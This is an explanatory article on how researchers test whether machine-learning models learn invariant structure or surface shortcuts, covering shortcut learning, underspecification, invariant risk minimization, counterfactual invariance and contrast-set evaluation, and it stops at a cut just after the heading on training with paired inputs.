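# Testing whether AI systems learn invariant structure rather than surface features

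## What the tests try to find out, and the argument behind them

Machine-learning models learn their behaviour from examples, not from rules that people write down. Training adjusts an image classifier, a program that labels photographs, until its labels match the ones people gave to a large set of pictures. The rule it learns for recognising cows may depend on the cows themselves or on something that usually appears with them, and either rule will give the right label most of the time. Researchers have built tests to find out which kind of rule a model has learned.

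In a standard example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), a network appears to classify cows well but fails when the cow is not on grass, because it had been relying on the grass. The original pictures come from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which tested a commercial classifier on three photographs. For cows on a pasture, the classifier returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a seaside picture, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore but no animal, and for the third picture they included "mammal" but not "cow".

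Three photographs are weak evidence, but the same work also measured error rates on images of wild animals. Beery and colleagues took images from automatic cameras at 20 places in the American Southwest and trained a classifier on images from ten of them. It mislabelled 19.06% of new images from those ten places and 41.04% of images from nine unfamiliar ones, although the species were much the same. The background may be partly to blame, because cropping each picture to a box around the animal lowered the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%. But the rate at unfamiliar places was still more than double the rate at familiar ones. Lighting, camera type and angle of view also differ from place to place, and cropping does not remove those differences.

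People now argue in similar terms about language models that write out steps of reasoning before they answer. In *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a July 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute reports "surface-level shortcuts" in models that do well on visual puzzles, and Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University suspects "approximate retrieval" from training text. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replies that models from GPT-5.5 onwards no longer have the flaw that Apple researchers reported.

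### The basic terms

A *surface feature* is a property of the input that can change without changing the correct answer, such as the pasture behind a cow in a photo or the child's name in an arithmetic problem. *Structure* means the relations in the input that determine the correct answer. In the arithmetic problem, these are the operations that link the quantities, which anyone can write down. For the cow, they involve the animal's shape and build, and people train a classifier because nobody has a formula for those.

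A *spurious correlation* is a statistical link between a surface feature and the answer that holds in some data but not in other data. A *shortcut* is a learned rule that works on the training data and on similar test data but fails when surface features change. A dataset can contain a spurious correlation without every model trained on it learning the shortcut. An *invariant* is what stays the same across a stated set of changes, so the claim that a model has learned the invariant is meaningless until someone states the set of changes.

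Where to draw the line between surface and structure is partly a choice. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder", and they point out that people, too, recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings. A program that only sorts photographs from Alpine farms could safely use grass as evidence of a cow, but grass becomes a surface feature if the program must also recognise cows on beaches.

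### Why an ordinary test set does not settle it

Developers usually check a model by splitting the available data at random. They train the model on one part (the training data) and keep back the other (the held-out test data) to test it on new examples. This is a good check against memorisation, because a model that has only stored its training examples will do badly on the rest.

Testing on a randomly held-out set doesn't detect shortcuts, because a random split puts the same spurious correlations into both parts. Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy problem in which they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could classify these pictures, and a held-out set with the same arrangement, by shape, by position,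 or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It did well on the held-out set but dropped to chance accuracy on pictures where position was no longer correlated with category, so it had learned to use position.

Separating the rules requires *out-of-distribution* data, which come from a different probability distribution than the training data. Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, contrast shortcuts with overfitting, which means fitting the accidents of the training examples. A test set from the same source is enough to estimate overfitting, but the damage from a shortcut depends on data nobody has seen yet. They trained a large network on handwritten digits whose colour went with the digit. It scored 0.999 on coloured test digits and 0.384 on ordinary ones. Guessing among ten digits would score about 0.1, so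 the network had also learned something about shape, though it had not needed much of this to classify the coloured digits.

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) shows that held-out accuracy can fail to reveal how a model generalizes, even when it is trained on a natural dataset rather than a toy one. The researchers trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of the final layer and in the order of the training examples. On held-out sentences, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They were then tested on sentence pairs where word overlap is misleading. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", though both sentences use the same words. Accuracy on these swaps ranged from 0% to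 66.2%, where chance is 50%.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this condition underspecification. A training procedure can return many models with equally good held-out scores, with no way to select the one that learned the right structure. They found it in medical imaging and in predictions from health records as well as in language. They distinguish it from a worse case, in which the shortcut earns a higher held-out score than the intended rule. For example, one skin-lesion classifier relied heavily on the surgical ink that doctors had put around lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink helped predict the label, possibly with information found nowhere else in the picture, so a model that ignored it would have scored lower on held-out data. That model would still have been better for a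 clinic where doctors had not yet marked the lesions.

### Four premises

So researchers change the surface features and watch the answers. Whatever form the test takes, the step from answers to a conclusion about the learned rule relies on an argument with four premises:

1. *Known answers*: the structure tells us the correct answer to every varied input.
2. *Equal difficulty*: the variation changes nothing else that affects performance.
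3. *Discrimination*: a rule based on surface features would answer differently.
4. *Coverage*: the inputs tested represent the variation that the claim is about.

When a model does well on the original inputs but badly on the varied ones, researchers may conclude that it relied on a shortcut, because a model that had learned the structural rule would have answered the varied inputs correctly too. This inference assumes that the correct answers to the varied inputs are known and that those inputs are otherwise no harder than the originals. If either assumption is false, the failure could have another explanation.

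The tests need known correct answers, but answer keys contain mistakes. All 100 copies of BERT got the same 526 held-out examples wrong, and McCoy and colleagues think some of those examples are arguably mislabeled. In one, the second sentence mentions a report that the first does not, yet the key marks it as following from the first. Varying an input may also change the correct answer without the tester noticing. There may even be no correct answer, as in a case Geirhos and colleagues mention, where a model is trained on photographs and tested on white noise.

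Equal difficulty is harder to check, because the tester has to know what is hard for the model, and human intuition is a poor guide. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, collect cases where models failed for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. One way to test a language model's grammar is to show it "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" and ask which is better. Another is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. The same model often does better under the second method, so part of its failure under the first comes from the question format. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024), Hu and Frank predicted that such extra demands would hurt weaker models most, as they do young children. Part of the gap in scores between a small model and a large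 one may therefore come from how well each handles these demands.

The same problem arises when the variation itself adds the extra demand. Lewis and Mitchell gave language models letter puzzles (if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?) in a shuffled alphabet. Scores fell, and they inferred that the models lacked a general ability to draw analogies. Webb and colleagues replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the shuffled version requires counting along an unfamiliar sequence, which the models did badly. If so, the lower scores reflect poor counting and don't show that the models lack the general ability.

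Even if both premises hold, failure shows only that the model did not apply the structural rule. To identify the shortcut it used, researchers have to look at the pattern of errors. A model that applies the rule "same words, so it follows" would get every doctor-and-lawyer swap wrong. The copy of BERT that scored 0% fits that prediction, whereas a model guessing at random would have scored about 50%.

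When a model handles the varied inputs as well as the originals, someone may conclude that it has learned the structure. That conclusion still requires a correct answer key, but it depends mainly on discrimination and coverage.

A test cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule if the shortcut still works after the inputs are varied. If the testers of the star-and-moon network had randomised the size of the shapes but not their positions, pixel counting would have failed and the position rule would have passed. Geirhos and colleagues tell a story, which they heard from a colleague and not from a publication, of rats that found their way through a maze, apparently by subtle differences in wall colour, though rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and because each colour had its own odour, no arrangement of painted walls could have separated the two explanations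 until the experimenters controlled for smell.

One practical check is to give the test to a system too simple to have learned the structure. When Dagaev and colleagues did this with their coloured digits, a minimal classifier came within 0.029 of the large network's score, which suggests that even a very simple system can succeed on those digits.

Coverage is about how far a claim goes beyond the inputs tested. If the animal classifier had done well at the nine unfamiliar places, that would have supported a claim about other cameras in the American Southwest, but it would have been little evidence about cameras in Kenya. Coverage also depends on which models were tested. A good result from one copy of BERT is evidence about that copy, but it could be badly misleading about the training method, because results varied widely across the other 99 copies.

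Psychologists distinguish *competence*, the underlying capacity, from *performance*, what shows on a given occasion. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a single success or failure doesn't settle whether a system has a competence. Geirhos and colleagues propose a maxim for machine learning, modelled on a similar one in animal psychology: never credit a high-level ability with what shortcut learning can adequately explain. Millière and Rathkopf object that researchers who study language models are biased, because they doubt successes more readily than failures. Both have a point. The maxim is a sound default for a success when nobody has checked whether the test can distinguish the ability from a shortcut. But it doesn't justify attributing every failure to a shortcut, since conclusions about failures depend on different premises.

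### What answers alone can establish

Even if all four premises hold and the model passes, it may not contain the rule the testers had in mind, because many rules give the same answers on any finite set of test inputs. If a problem has N possible inputs, each with a yes-or-no answer, and the test uses n of them, then 2^(N−n) different rules would get a perfect score, one for each way of answering the untested inputs. With only 20 untested inputs, there are more than a million such rules.

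The test results do not rule out these rules, although most are absurd and no training procedure would produce them. Ruling them out requires an assumption about the learner's *inductive bias*, its tendency to acquire some rules rather than others. This bias depends on the design of the network and the training method as well as on the data. Sometimes the design alone excludes a rival rule. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters all over an image, could not have used the position shortcut in the stars and moons example.

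Even a complete list of a model's answers would not show how it produced them, since two different procedures can give identical answers. Millière and Rathkopf imagine a network that adds numbers by a general method unlike the human one. They would call this network competent at addition, but would not say the same of a giant table of memorised sums, which cannot answer a sum it does not contain. That seems right when the test is whether a model's answers follow the structure, rather than surface features, across the stated changes, because an unfamiliar method can produce such answers as well as a familiar one.

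A model may also contain two rules at once. Millière and Rathkopf cite work by Nanda and colleagues on a network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The network's test scores stayed low after it had formed a general method, because memorised answers kept interfering with that method until further training removed them. A tester who saw only the scores would have concluded that the network had no general method.

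Evidence from inside a model can help with this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes how Juneja and colleagues followed up on the 100 copies of BERT by examining where each copy lay in the space of possible weights. The copies that did relatively well on the misleading sentences lay in one low-error region and the word-overlap copies in another, so in this case the difference in answers corresponded to a difference in weights.

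A model's answers alone can rule out only the rival explanations that someone has named. D'Amour and colleagues recommend writing down the behaviour one expects from a model as a "contract" and then designing inputs that could show the model breaking it. If a network still tells stars from moons after the testers randomise size and then position, it was not relying on the number of white pixels or on where the shapes appeared. It may be using shape, or some other rule that nobody has thought to test, such as looking only for sharp corners.

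## Three definitions of invariance

An invariant is always relative to a set of changes, which researchers specify in three main ways: by listing transformations of the input, by gathering data from several sources, or by asking what the input would have been if one attribute had been different. Each way gives a different definition, and a model can satisfy one and fail another.

### Invariance under transformations

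Write f for the function that a model computes, x for an input and G for a stated set of transformations. The model is invariant under G if

f(g(x)) = f(x) for every g in G and every input x.

For the stars and moons, G could contain every shift of the picture. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021), a long treatment of symmetry in neural networks, takes G to be a group. This means that applying two transformations in a row is the same as applying some other transformation in the set, and that for every transformation, the set contains one that undoes it. Shifts form a group, which makes testing easier. If a one-pixel shift never changes the answer for any picture, then a fifty-pixel shift can't change it either, because it is the same as fifty one-pixel shifts.

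The premise that the correct answers are known can hold for each small change but fail for a long series of them. Turning a handwritten 6 by one degree leaves it a 6, but 180 such turns make it a 9. A classifier whose answer never changed when a picture was turned by one degree would have to give both digits the same answer.

The task determines which transformations belong in G. *Geometric Deep Learning* contrasts slides of human tissue with road signs. A technician can put a slide under the microscope either way up, so a mirror image should get the same diagnosis, but mirroring a road sign could change its meaning.

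Sometimes the output should change with the input. A model that marks which pixels of a photograph belong to a cow should move its marks when the cow moves. This is called *equivariance*: f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)), where g′ is the change that g should produce in the output. Invariance is the special case in which g′ does nothing, as *A Survey of Geometric Graph Neural Networks* (2024) points out. The distinction also matters for word problems. If Anna has three apples and Ben has two, changing "Anna" to "Maria" shouldn't affect the answer to "how many apples are there?", but it has to change the answer to "who has more?". A tester who expected the same answer to the second question after the name change would mark a correct model wrong.

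Designers can build this kind of invariance into a network. Each layer of a convolutional network is equivariant to shifts, so when the picture moves, the pattern of activity moves with it. A final step, global pooling, summarises the pattern over all positions, so the summary is the same wherever the object was. Another method is data augmentation, which adds transformed copies of the examples to the training data.

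Both methods require someone to write down the transformation. This is easy for shifts but hard for changes such as moving a cow to a different background. Even a perfectly shift-invariant classifier can still recognise cows by the grass around them. The next definition is meant for invariances that nobody can specify in advance.

### Invariance across environments

An *environment* is one source or condition of data, such as one hospital, with its own probability distribution. The idea of comparing environments to find what stays fixed comes from the study of cause and effect. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) starts from a known property of causal models. The distribution of a quantity Y, given all its direct causes, stays the same when someone interferes with other variables, as long as nobody interferes with Y itself. Economists discussed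 this property in the 1940s under the name "autonomy".

Peters and colleagues turned this property into a method, invariant causal prediction. For each possible set of variables, the method tests whether the relation between those variables and Y is the same in every environment. It discards the sets that fail and reports only the variables that appear in every set that passes. One example uses experiments in which biologists knocked out genes. The activity of a gene called YMR321C varied more in the altered samples than in the untouched ones, so the empty set of predictors failed. Once Peters and colleagues took the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, into account, they could no longer detect a difference, so the set containing only YPL273W passed, which left that gene as a possible cause.

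The method works only if the environments differ. If they are all alike, many sets of variables pass the test. Those sets may have no variable in common, in which case the method returns nothing.

Photographs pose two further problems for it. No single pixel is a cause of anything interesting, and the number of possible sets doubles with every added variable. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, therefore replaced the choice among given variables with a learned *representation*, a function Φ that turns the raw input into features. A classifier w then turns the features into a prediction. Let R_e be the *risk* in environment e, meaning the average penalty for wrong predictions there. Their definition is that Φ elicits an invariant predictor if a single w is the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every environment at once. The training objective follows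 from it:

minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to w ∈ arg min_v R_e(v∘Φ) for every training environment e.

The first line minimizes the total prediction error across the training environments. The second excludes any representation for which a different classifier v would have lower error in some environment. Both are necessary, because a model that ignores its input can satisfy the second line without making useful predictions.

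A small example from the same work shows what the constraint excludes. A quantity X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

Suppose σ² is 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second. The best linear prediction of Y from X₁ alone is 1 × X₁ in both. The best multiplier for X₂ alone is 0.952 in the first and 0.976 in the second. With both variables, the best weights on X₁ and X₂ are 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. Ordinary training would rely almost entirely on X₂, which tracks Y closely. But if a new environment holds X₂ fixed at a million, the predictions will be wrong by about a million, while the rule that uses only X₁ is unaffected. Invariant causal prediction can't handle this example, because it requires the prediction errors to have the same distribution everywhere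 and the noise in Y differs between the environments. Arjovsky and colleagues require only that the average of Y, given the features, stays the same.

The constraint is hard to enforce exactly, since checking it means solving one optimisation problem inside another. The version they actually ran fixes w at the number 1 and adds a penalty:

minimise Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ‖∇_w R_e(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient ∇_w taken at w = 1.

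The gradient measures how fast the risk in environment e would change if all the predictions were multiplied by a number slightly different from 1. If it is zero in every environment, such a rescaling would not lower the risk in any of them. The number λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to accuracy. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski later proved in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) that the method can fail to find the invariant predictor, but the method's best-known demonstration went fairly well.

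### Coloured MNIST, with the arithmetic

MNIST is a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues labelled each image 0 if the digit was 0 to 4 and 1 if it was 5 to 9. They then flipped a random 25% of the labels, so that even a model that read every digit correctly would be wrong a quarter of the time. Next, they coloured most images to match their labels, red for 1 and green for 0, and gave the rest the opposite colour. Colour matched the label for 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment.

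A rule that classifies by shape scores 75% in all three environments. A rule that classifies by colour scores 80% and 90% in the two training environments, an average of 85%, but 10% in the test environment. The table compares these calculated scores with those of trained networks, averaged over ten runs.

| Rule or training method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Shape rule (calculated) | 75% | 75% |
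| Colour rule (calculated) | 85% | 10% |
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Ordinary training produced a network that relied on colour. When shape and colour disagree in the training environments, colour predicts the label better, so no combination of the two can beat 85% on fresh images. The network reached 87.4% in training, probably because it had also memorised some of the random label flips. It scored 17.1% on the test images. A model that read both cues perfectly would get that score by following colour in about 89% of the cases where the cues disagreed. The same calculation gives about 12% for invariant risk minimization, and misread digits account for part of that. So the method greatly reduced the reliance on colour, without quite matching a network that never saw colour.

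It could do this because colour predicted the label more reliably in one training environment than in the other. Given only that an image is red, the best estimate of the probability that its label is 1 is 80% in one environment and 90% in the other, so no single estimate is best in both. Given only the shape, the best estimate is 75% in both. This works only if the penalty depends on the estimated probability. If the penalty only counted right and wrong answers, following the colour would be the best use of colour in both environments, and colour would satisfy the definition.

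The usual random split throws this information away. Arjovsky and colleagues note that the makers of MNIST shuffled together digits from different writers, so nobody can tell which regularities held for every writer.

### Counterfactual invariance

A shortcut can pass a test of invariance across environments if it works equally well in all of them. For example, if doctors at every clinic have the same habits for marking suspicious lesions, the surgical ink that the skin-lesion classifier relied on will predict cancer equally well at every clinic. We would still want the classifier to give the same verdict on a lesion whether or not a doctor had marked it.

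Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, made this idea precise. Let Z be an attribute that shouldn't matter, and let X(z) be the input we would have seen if Z had been z and all else had been equal. A predictor f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

except possibly in cases that have probability zero. This resembles invariance under transformations, but X(z) includes everything that would have followed from the change. In one of their examples, a model predicts the star rating of a film from a review, and Z is the film's genre. Swapping "Adam Sandler" for "Hugh Grant" is a transformation that anyone can program. If the film really had been a romance instead of a comedy, the reviewer might have described different scenes as well.

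Ordinary data never contain both X(z) and X(z′), since each review was written about one film. Veitch and colleagues therefore asked what pattern a counterfactually invariant predictor would produce in the data we do have. The pattern depends on whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label.

In the film example the label comes first, because the reviewer's opinion shapes the text. Here the predictions must be independent of genre *among reviews with the same rating*. They may still differ by genre overall, because if fans of romantic comedies give higher ratings, a good predictor will predict higher ratings for romantic comedies.

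Now suppose the task is to predict how many readers will vote a product review helpful, and Z is whether the review is positive. The text causes the votes. Suppose also that positive reviews get more votes only because books attract both praise and readers who like to vote. In this case the predictions must have the same distribution for positive and negative reviews *overall*. Comparing only reviews with equal votes would be misleading: a shoe review with many votes probably earned them by being well written, while a book review may have got them from generous voters. The comparison would create a link between tone and quality that doesn't exist in the full data. (If the link between tone and votes comes instead from how someone selected the sample, and is otherwise spurious, the same-label pattern applies again.)

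Coloured MNIST follows the same-label pattern because its colours depend only on the label. In the environment where colour and label agree 90% of the time, the shape rule predicts label 1 for 70% of red images and 30% of green ones. Among images whose label is 1, it predicts 1 for 75% of each colour. A tester who required equal rates across all red and green images would therefore reject the shape rule, which the test is meant to reward.

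Veitch and colleagues also tested this on real text by training BERT with a penalty for departing from one pattern or the other. In Amazon clothing reviews, where the label causes the text, they altered the words "the" and "a" to carry a hidden signal, then reversed the signal to see whether the predicted score changed. The share of changed predictions fell to 1.4% with the matching penalty, compared with 2.8% at best with the other penalty. In a second experiment, where the model had to recognise clothing products from their reviews, they swapped positive adjectives for negative ones. The mismatched penalty made models more sensitive to the swap than models trained without a penalty.

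So a tester has to know the causal direction, and people can disagree about it. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue between two students. One cites Bernhard Schölkopf's view that a handwritten digit is an effect of the number the writer had in mind. The other replies that the labels in most such datasets come from people who looked at the image, so the image causes the label. I think neither position holds in general, because the causal direction depends on where a dataset's labels came from.

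Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, showed that a predictor can have the right independence pattern and still change its answer every time Z changes. Their example uses a coin toss, but it carries over to film reviews. Imagine a classifier that calls a review positive if it names Adam Sandler and has an even number of words, or if it names Hugh Grant and has an odd number. If even and odd lengths are equally common everywhere, half the reviews of each genre come out positive at every rating. The independence pattern holds, yet swapping the two names reverses every prediction. Fawkes and Evans proved that no set of such patterns limits how often this happens. The statistical check can therefore rule out counterfactual invariance but not establish it, so a tester who can make realistic pairs of inputs should use them.

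They also found that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, a counterfactually invariant predictor can use only the parts of the input that Z doesn't affect. If Z affects every part, the only such predictor is one that always gives the same answer.

### Which changes in the data each definition tolerates

A model's data can change in three standard ways between training and use. In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs, P(X), changes but the probability of each label given the input, P(Y|X), does not, as when a wildlife camera starts taking more pictures at night. In *label shift*, the share of each label, P(Y), changes but the mix of inputs within each label, P(X|Y), stays the same, as when a disease becomes rarer but its symptoms don't change. In *concept shift*, P(Y|X) changes, so the same input now calls for a different prediction.

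Coloured MNIST has concept shift if X is the whole image, because the probability that a red 7 has label 1 is 92% in one training environment, 96% in the other and 25% in the test environment. If X is only the shape, there is no concept shift, because the probability that a 7 has label 1 is 75% in all three. Whether there is concept shift therefore depends on which features we condition on, and invariant risk minimization in effect searches for features for which there is none.

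Invariance under transformations protects against covariate shift when the new inputs are old ones transformed by members of G. For example, a translation-invariant classifier will do just as well if the cows in the new images all appear further to the left. Invariance of this kind offers no guarantee against other covariate shifts, label shift, or concept shift.

Invariance across environments handles covariate shift more broadly, because changing the mix of inputs doesn't change the best prediction for each one. But Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that, without further assumptions, there is no reason to trust a predictor on inputs unlike any in the training environments. Invariance across environments also handles concept shift when the relationship between the chosen features and the label stays the same, as in Coloured MNIST.

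But when the label causes the input, label shift can change the best prediction from a feature. Suppose a shadow on a scan appears in 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones at every hospital. A patient with the shadow has a 90% chance of being ill at a hospital where half the patients are ill, but a 50% chance at one where a tenth are. The best prediction from the shadow differs between the hospitals, so the shadow fails the definition even though it is a real sign of the disease. If the make of the scanner has no effect on the shadow, a predictor that uses only the shadow is still counterfactually invariant to the make of scanner.

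Counterfactual invariance addresses changes in how Z relates to the label, which are concept shifts with respect to the whole input. Veitch and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on the causal structure, the best counterfactually invariant predictor in the training data is also the best one after such a change. They assume that the causal relations and the share of each label stay fixed. Their experiments agree with the theory. In the helpfulness data, tone and votes matched in 30% of training examples, and a model trained without a penalty did worse than chance on data where they matched in 80%. Models with the matching penalty did better on the shifted data but were somewhat less accurate on data like the training data.

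Label shift does limited damage when predictions follow the same-label pattern. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which presents a software library for testing models on data whose sources change, works through this case. The accuracy on each label stays the same when the link to Z changes, so overall accuracy depends only on how common each label is. For example, a model that is right on 90% of positive cases and 60% of negative ones scores 75% when the two are equally common and 87% when nine in ten cases are positive.

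This protection can reduce accuracy even where nothing has shifted. Veitch and colleagues give the example of a reviewer whose enthusiasm leads them to write a longer, more detailed review, and the added length makes the review more helpful to readers. A predictor that is counterfactually invariant to tone has to ignore this extra length, even though it would have helped prediction on every website.

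## Paired inputs and what a change should do to the answer

A tester who can change one thing in an input and keep it realistic can run the model on both versions and compare the answers. In an *invariance pair*, the inputs differ only in surface features, so the correct answer stays the same. "The food in Chicago was wonderful" and "the food in Dallas was wonderful" are both positive reviews. In a *contrast pair*, the inputs look alike but differ in structure, so the correct answer changes. Changing "the food was wonderful" to "the food was hardly wonderful" makes the review negative.

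Testers need both pairs whose answer should stay the same and pairs whose answer should change, because a useless program can pass either kind alone. A program that labels every review positive passes any test that only checks whether the answer stays the same. A program that reverses its answer after every edit gets the second half of a contrast pair right whenever it gets the first half right, but it would also wrongly reverse its answer when the edit only changed Chicago to Dallas.

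*Contrast Sets for Evaluating Language-Guided Robot Policies* (Anwar, Gupta and Thomason, 2024) sorts changes by whether the tester alters the instruction or the scene, and by whether the robot should then behave differently. In one task, a simulated arm pushes blocks around a table. The researchers left out every change to this task that kept the goal the same, because they did not reset the table between runs. The blocks might already have been in the right place, and a robot that did nothing would then have passed. Changes that altered the goal were more informative. In one case, the researchers changed "right" to "left" in an instruction, and the arm still pushed the block to the right.

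### How testers write the pairs

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, a method and software tool modeled on ordinary software testing. CheckList has three types of test. A minimum functionality test checks one ability, such as handling negation, on a set of simple examples with known answers. An invariance test changes an irrelevant detail, such as the city named in a tweet to an airline, and the answer should stay the same. A directional test makes a change that should move the answer in only one direction, if at all. For example, adding an insult to the tweet should not make the predicted sentiment more positive.

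Invariance and directional tests compare a model's answers with each other, so testers can run them on any tweets they have, without an answer key. However, a model that makes the same mistake on both versions of a tweet will still pass.

Some invariance pairs are guaranteed to have the same structure. For example, the same graph (a network of points and links) can be described in words in many ways. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), a review of language models on structured data, cites an experiment by Fatemi and colleagues that varied only the description and kept the graph, task and model fixed. Accuracy changed by 4.8 to 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task. Since the graph never changed, neither did the correct answer. The descriptions may not have been equally difficult, though, since one may list the links in a form that makes them easier to count.

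A simple program can swap city names, but it can't easily write contrast pairs, because a task like flipping the verdict of a film review requires understanding the review. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) therefore had experts write them by hand. In most cases these were the people who had built the original dataset. The experts slightly edited examples from the test set, usually so that the correct answer changed. An original together with its edited versions is a *contrast set*. In one, the original sentence correctly states that two chow dogs of similar colour are face to face in a photograph. The edited sentences are all false because they change the dogs to cats, the two to three, or the similar colours to different ones.

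The edits are small so that most of the original's accidental cues remain. A model that relies on those cues will then tend to repeat its old answer, which supports the premise of discrimination. The experts also tried to break known regularities. DROP is a set of questions about numbers and events in a passage, and those about the order of events usually follow the order of the text. The experts therefore swapped the events in the question, moved them in the passage, or exchanged their dates.

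The people who wrote the edits did not check which ones a model got wrong, because a test built around one model's mistakes may be of little use for evaluating the next model. For most datasets, each edit took one to three minutes, so 1,000 edits took 17 to 50 hours.

### Scoring the pair instead of the example

*Consistency* is the share of pairs, or larger groups, in which the model answers every member correctly. For pairs, the accuracy on the originals, a, and the accuracy on the variants, b, limit the consistency, c, but don't determine it. The share of pairs with both answers wrong is 1 − a − b + c, which can't be negative, so c is at least a + b − 1. Consistency also can't exceed the smaller of a and b.

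Suppose a model gets 90% of the originals and 80% of the variants right. Its consistency, the share of pairs in which it gets both right, can range from 70% to 80%. If its errors on originals and variants were independent, its consistency would be 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%.

| Consistency | Only the original right | Only the variant right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 72% | 18% | 8% | 2% |
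| 70% | 20% | 10% | 0% |

If a model answers 90% of the originals and 80% of the variants correctly, it could get both halves right in anywhere from 70% to 80% of pairs. At 80%, every pair with a correct variant also has a correct original. A tenth of the problems are too hard for the model in either version, and the edit makes it fail another tenth. At 72%, success on one half doesn't predict success on the other. For invariance pairs that is already a bad sign, because both halves pose the same problem, and a model that worked from the structure should tend to get both right or both wrong. At 70%, the model never fails both halves of a pair, so it gets the variant right for every original it gets wrong.

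The two middle columns, which together make up 10%, 26% and 30% of pairs, contain the pairs where the model got one answer right and one wrong. When the answers are yes or no, this means that the model changed its answer to an invariance pair when it should not have, or gave the same answer to both halves of a contrast pair when it should have changed. A consistency of 70% would therefore suggest an unstable model if it came from invariance pairs and a rigid one if it came from contrast pairs.

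### What the contrast sets found

Gardner and colleagues wrote contrast sets for ten datasets and tested one model on each, at or near the best available at the time.

| Dataset and task | Variants per original | Original test score | Contrast score | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2: is a sentence true of two photographs? | 2.1 | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| IMDb: is a film review positive? | 1 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
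| MATRES: which event came first? | 1.7 | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English: which word does a phrase attach to? | 1 | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM: is a statement for or against a claim? | 1 | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| DROP: numbers and events in a passage | 1.5 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref: who or what does a passage refer to? | 1.7 | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES: applying a passage to a new situation | 1 | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
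| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a passage | 4.8 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO: is an answer about time plausible? | 1 | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

Scores fell on all ten datasets, by between 4.6 and 25.7 points. The datasets use different scoring rules, so the drops are only roughly comparable. The consistency figures are even less comparable because the groups differ in size. On BoolQ, the model had to answer nearly six questions correctly, on average, to pass a group. If its errors were independent, it would have passed about 17% of groups, so its consistency of 59% is much better than it looks.

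UD English has only one variant per original. It pairs sentences such as "They demanded talks with local US commanders" and "They demanded talks with great urgency". In the first, the phrase beginning with "with" describes the talks, and in the second it describes the demanding. If the model's errors were independent, its consistency would be about 30%, but it was 17.3%. Gardner and colleagues conclude that the model had a fixed preference for one of the two words and almost never changed it in response to the rest of the phrase. A fixed preference gets one sentence in each pair right and the other wrong, which pushes consistency below 30%.

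To check whether the edited examples were simply harder, the researchers answered examples from four of the datasets themselves, excluding anyone who had written the edits. On film reviews, their score fell by 0.4 points, compared with 9.6 for the model. On Quoref, it fell by 6.8 points, compared with 15.1 for the model, so extra difficulty may explain a fair part of the model's drop. They did not run this check on DROP or MC-TACO, where the models' scores fell most.

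Difficulty is a particular concern with the DROP edits, because some of them added a reasoning step to the question. But the model scored 67.5 on those questions and only 47.3 on ones where the experts had reordered the events, which broke the link between order in the text and order in time. These scores fit a shortcut better than general difficulty.

All of these figures come from older systems, such as BERT and its close relatives, which researchers trained separately for each dataset, and they don't show how a current language model would score. Like any finite test, a contrast set leaves some inputs untested, so Gardner and colleagues warn that it can show that a model has failed to learn the intended structure, but not that it has succeeded.

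### Training on the pairs

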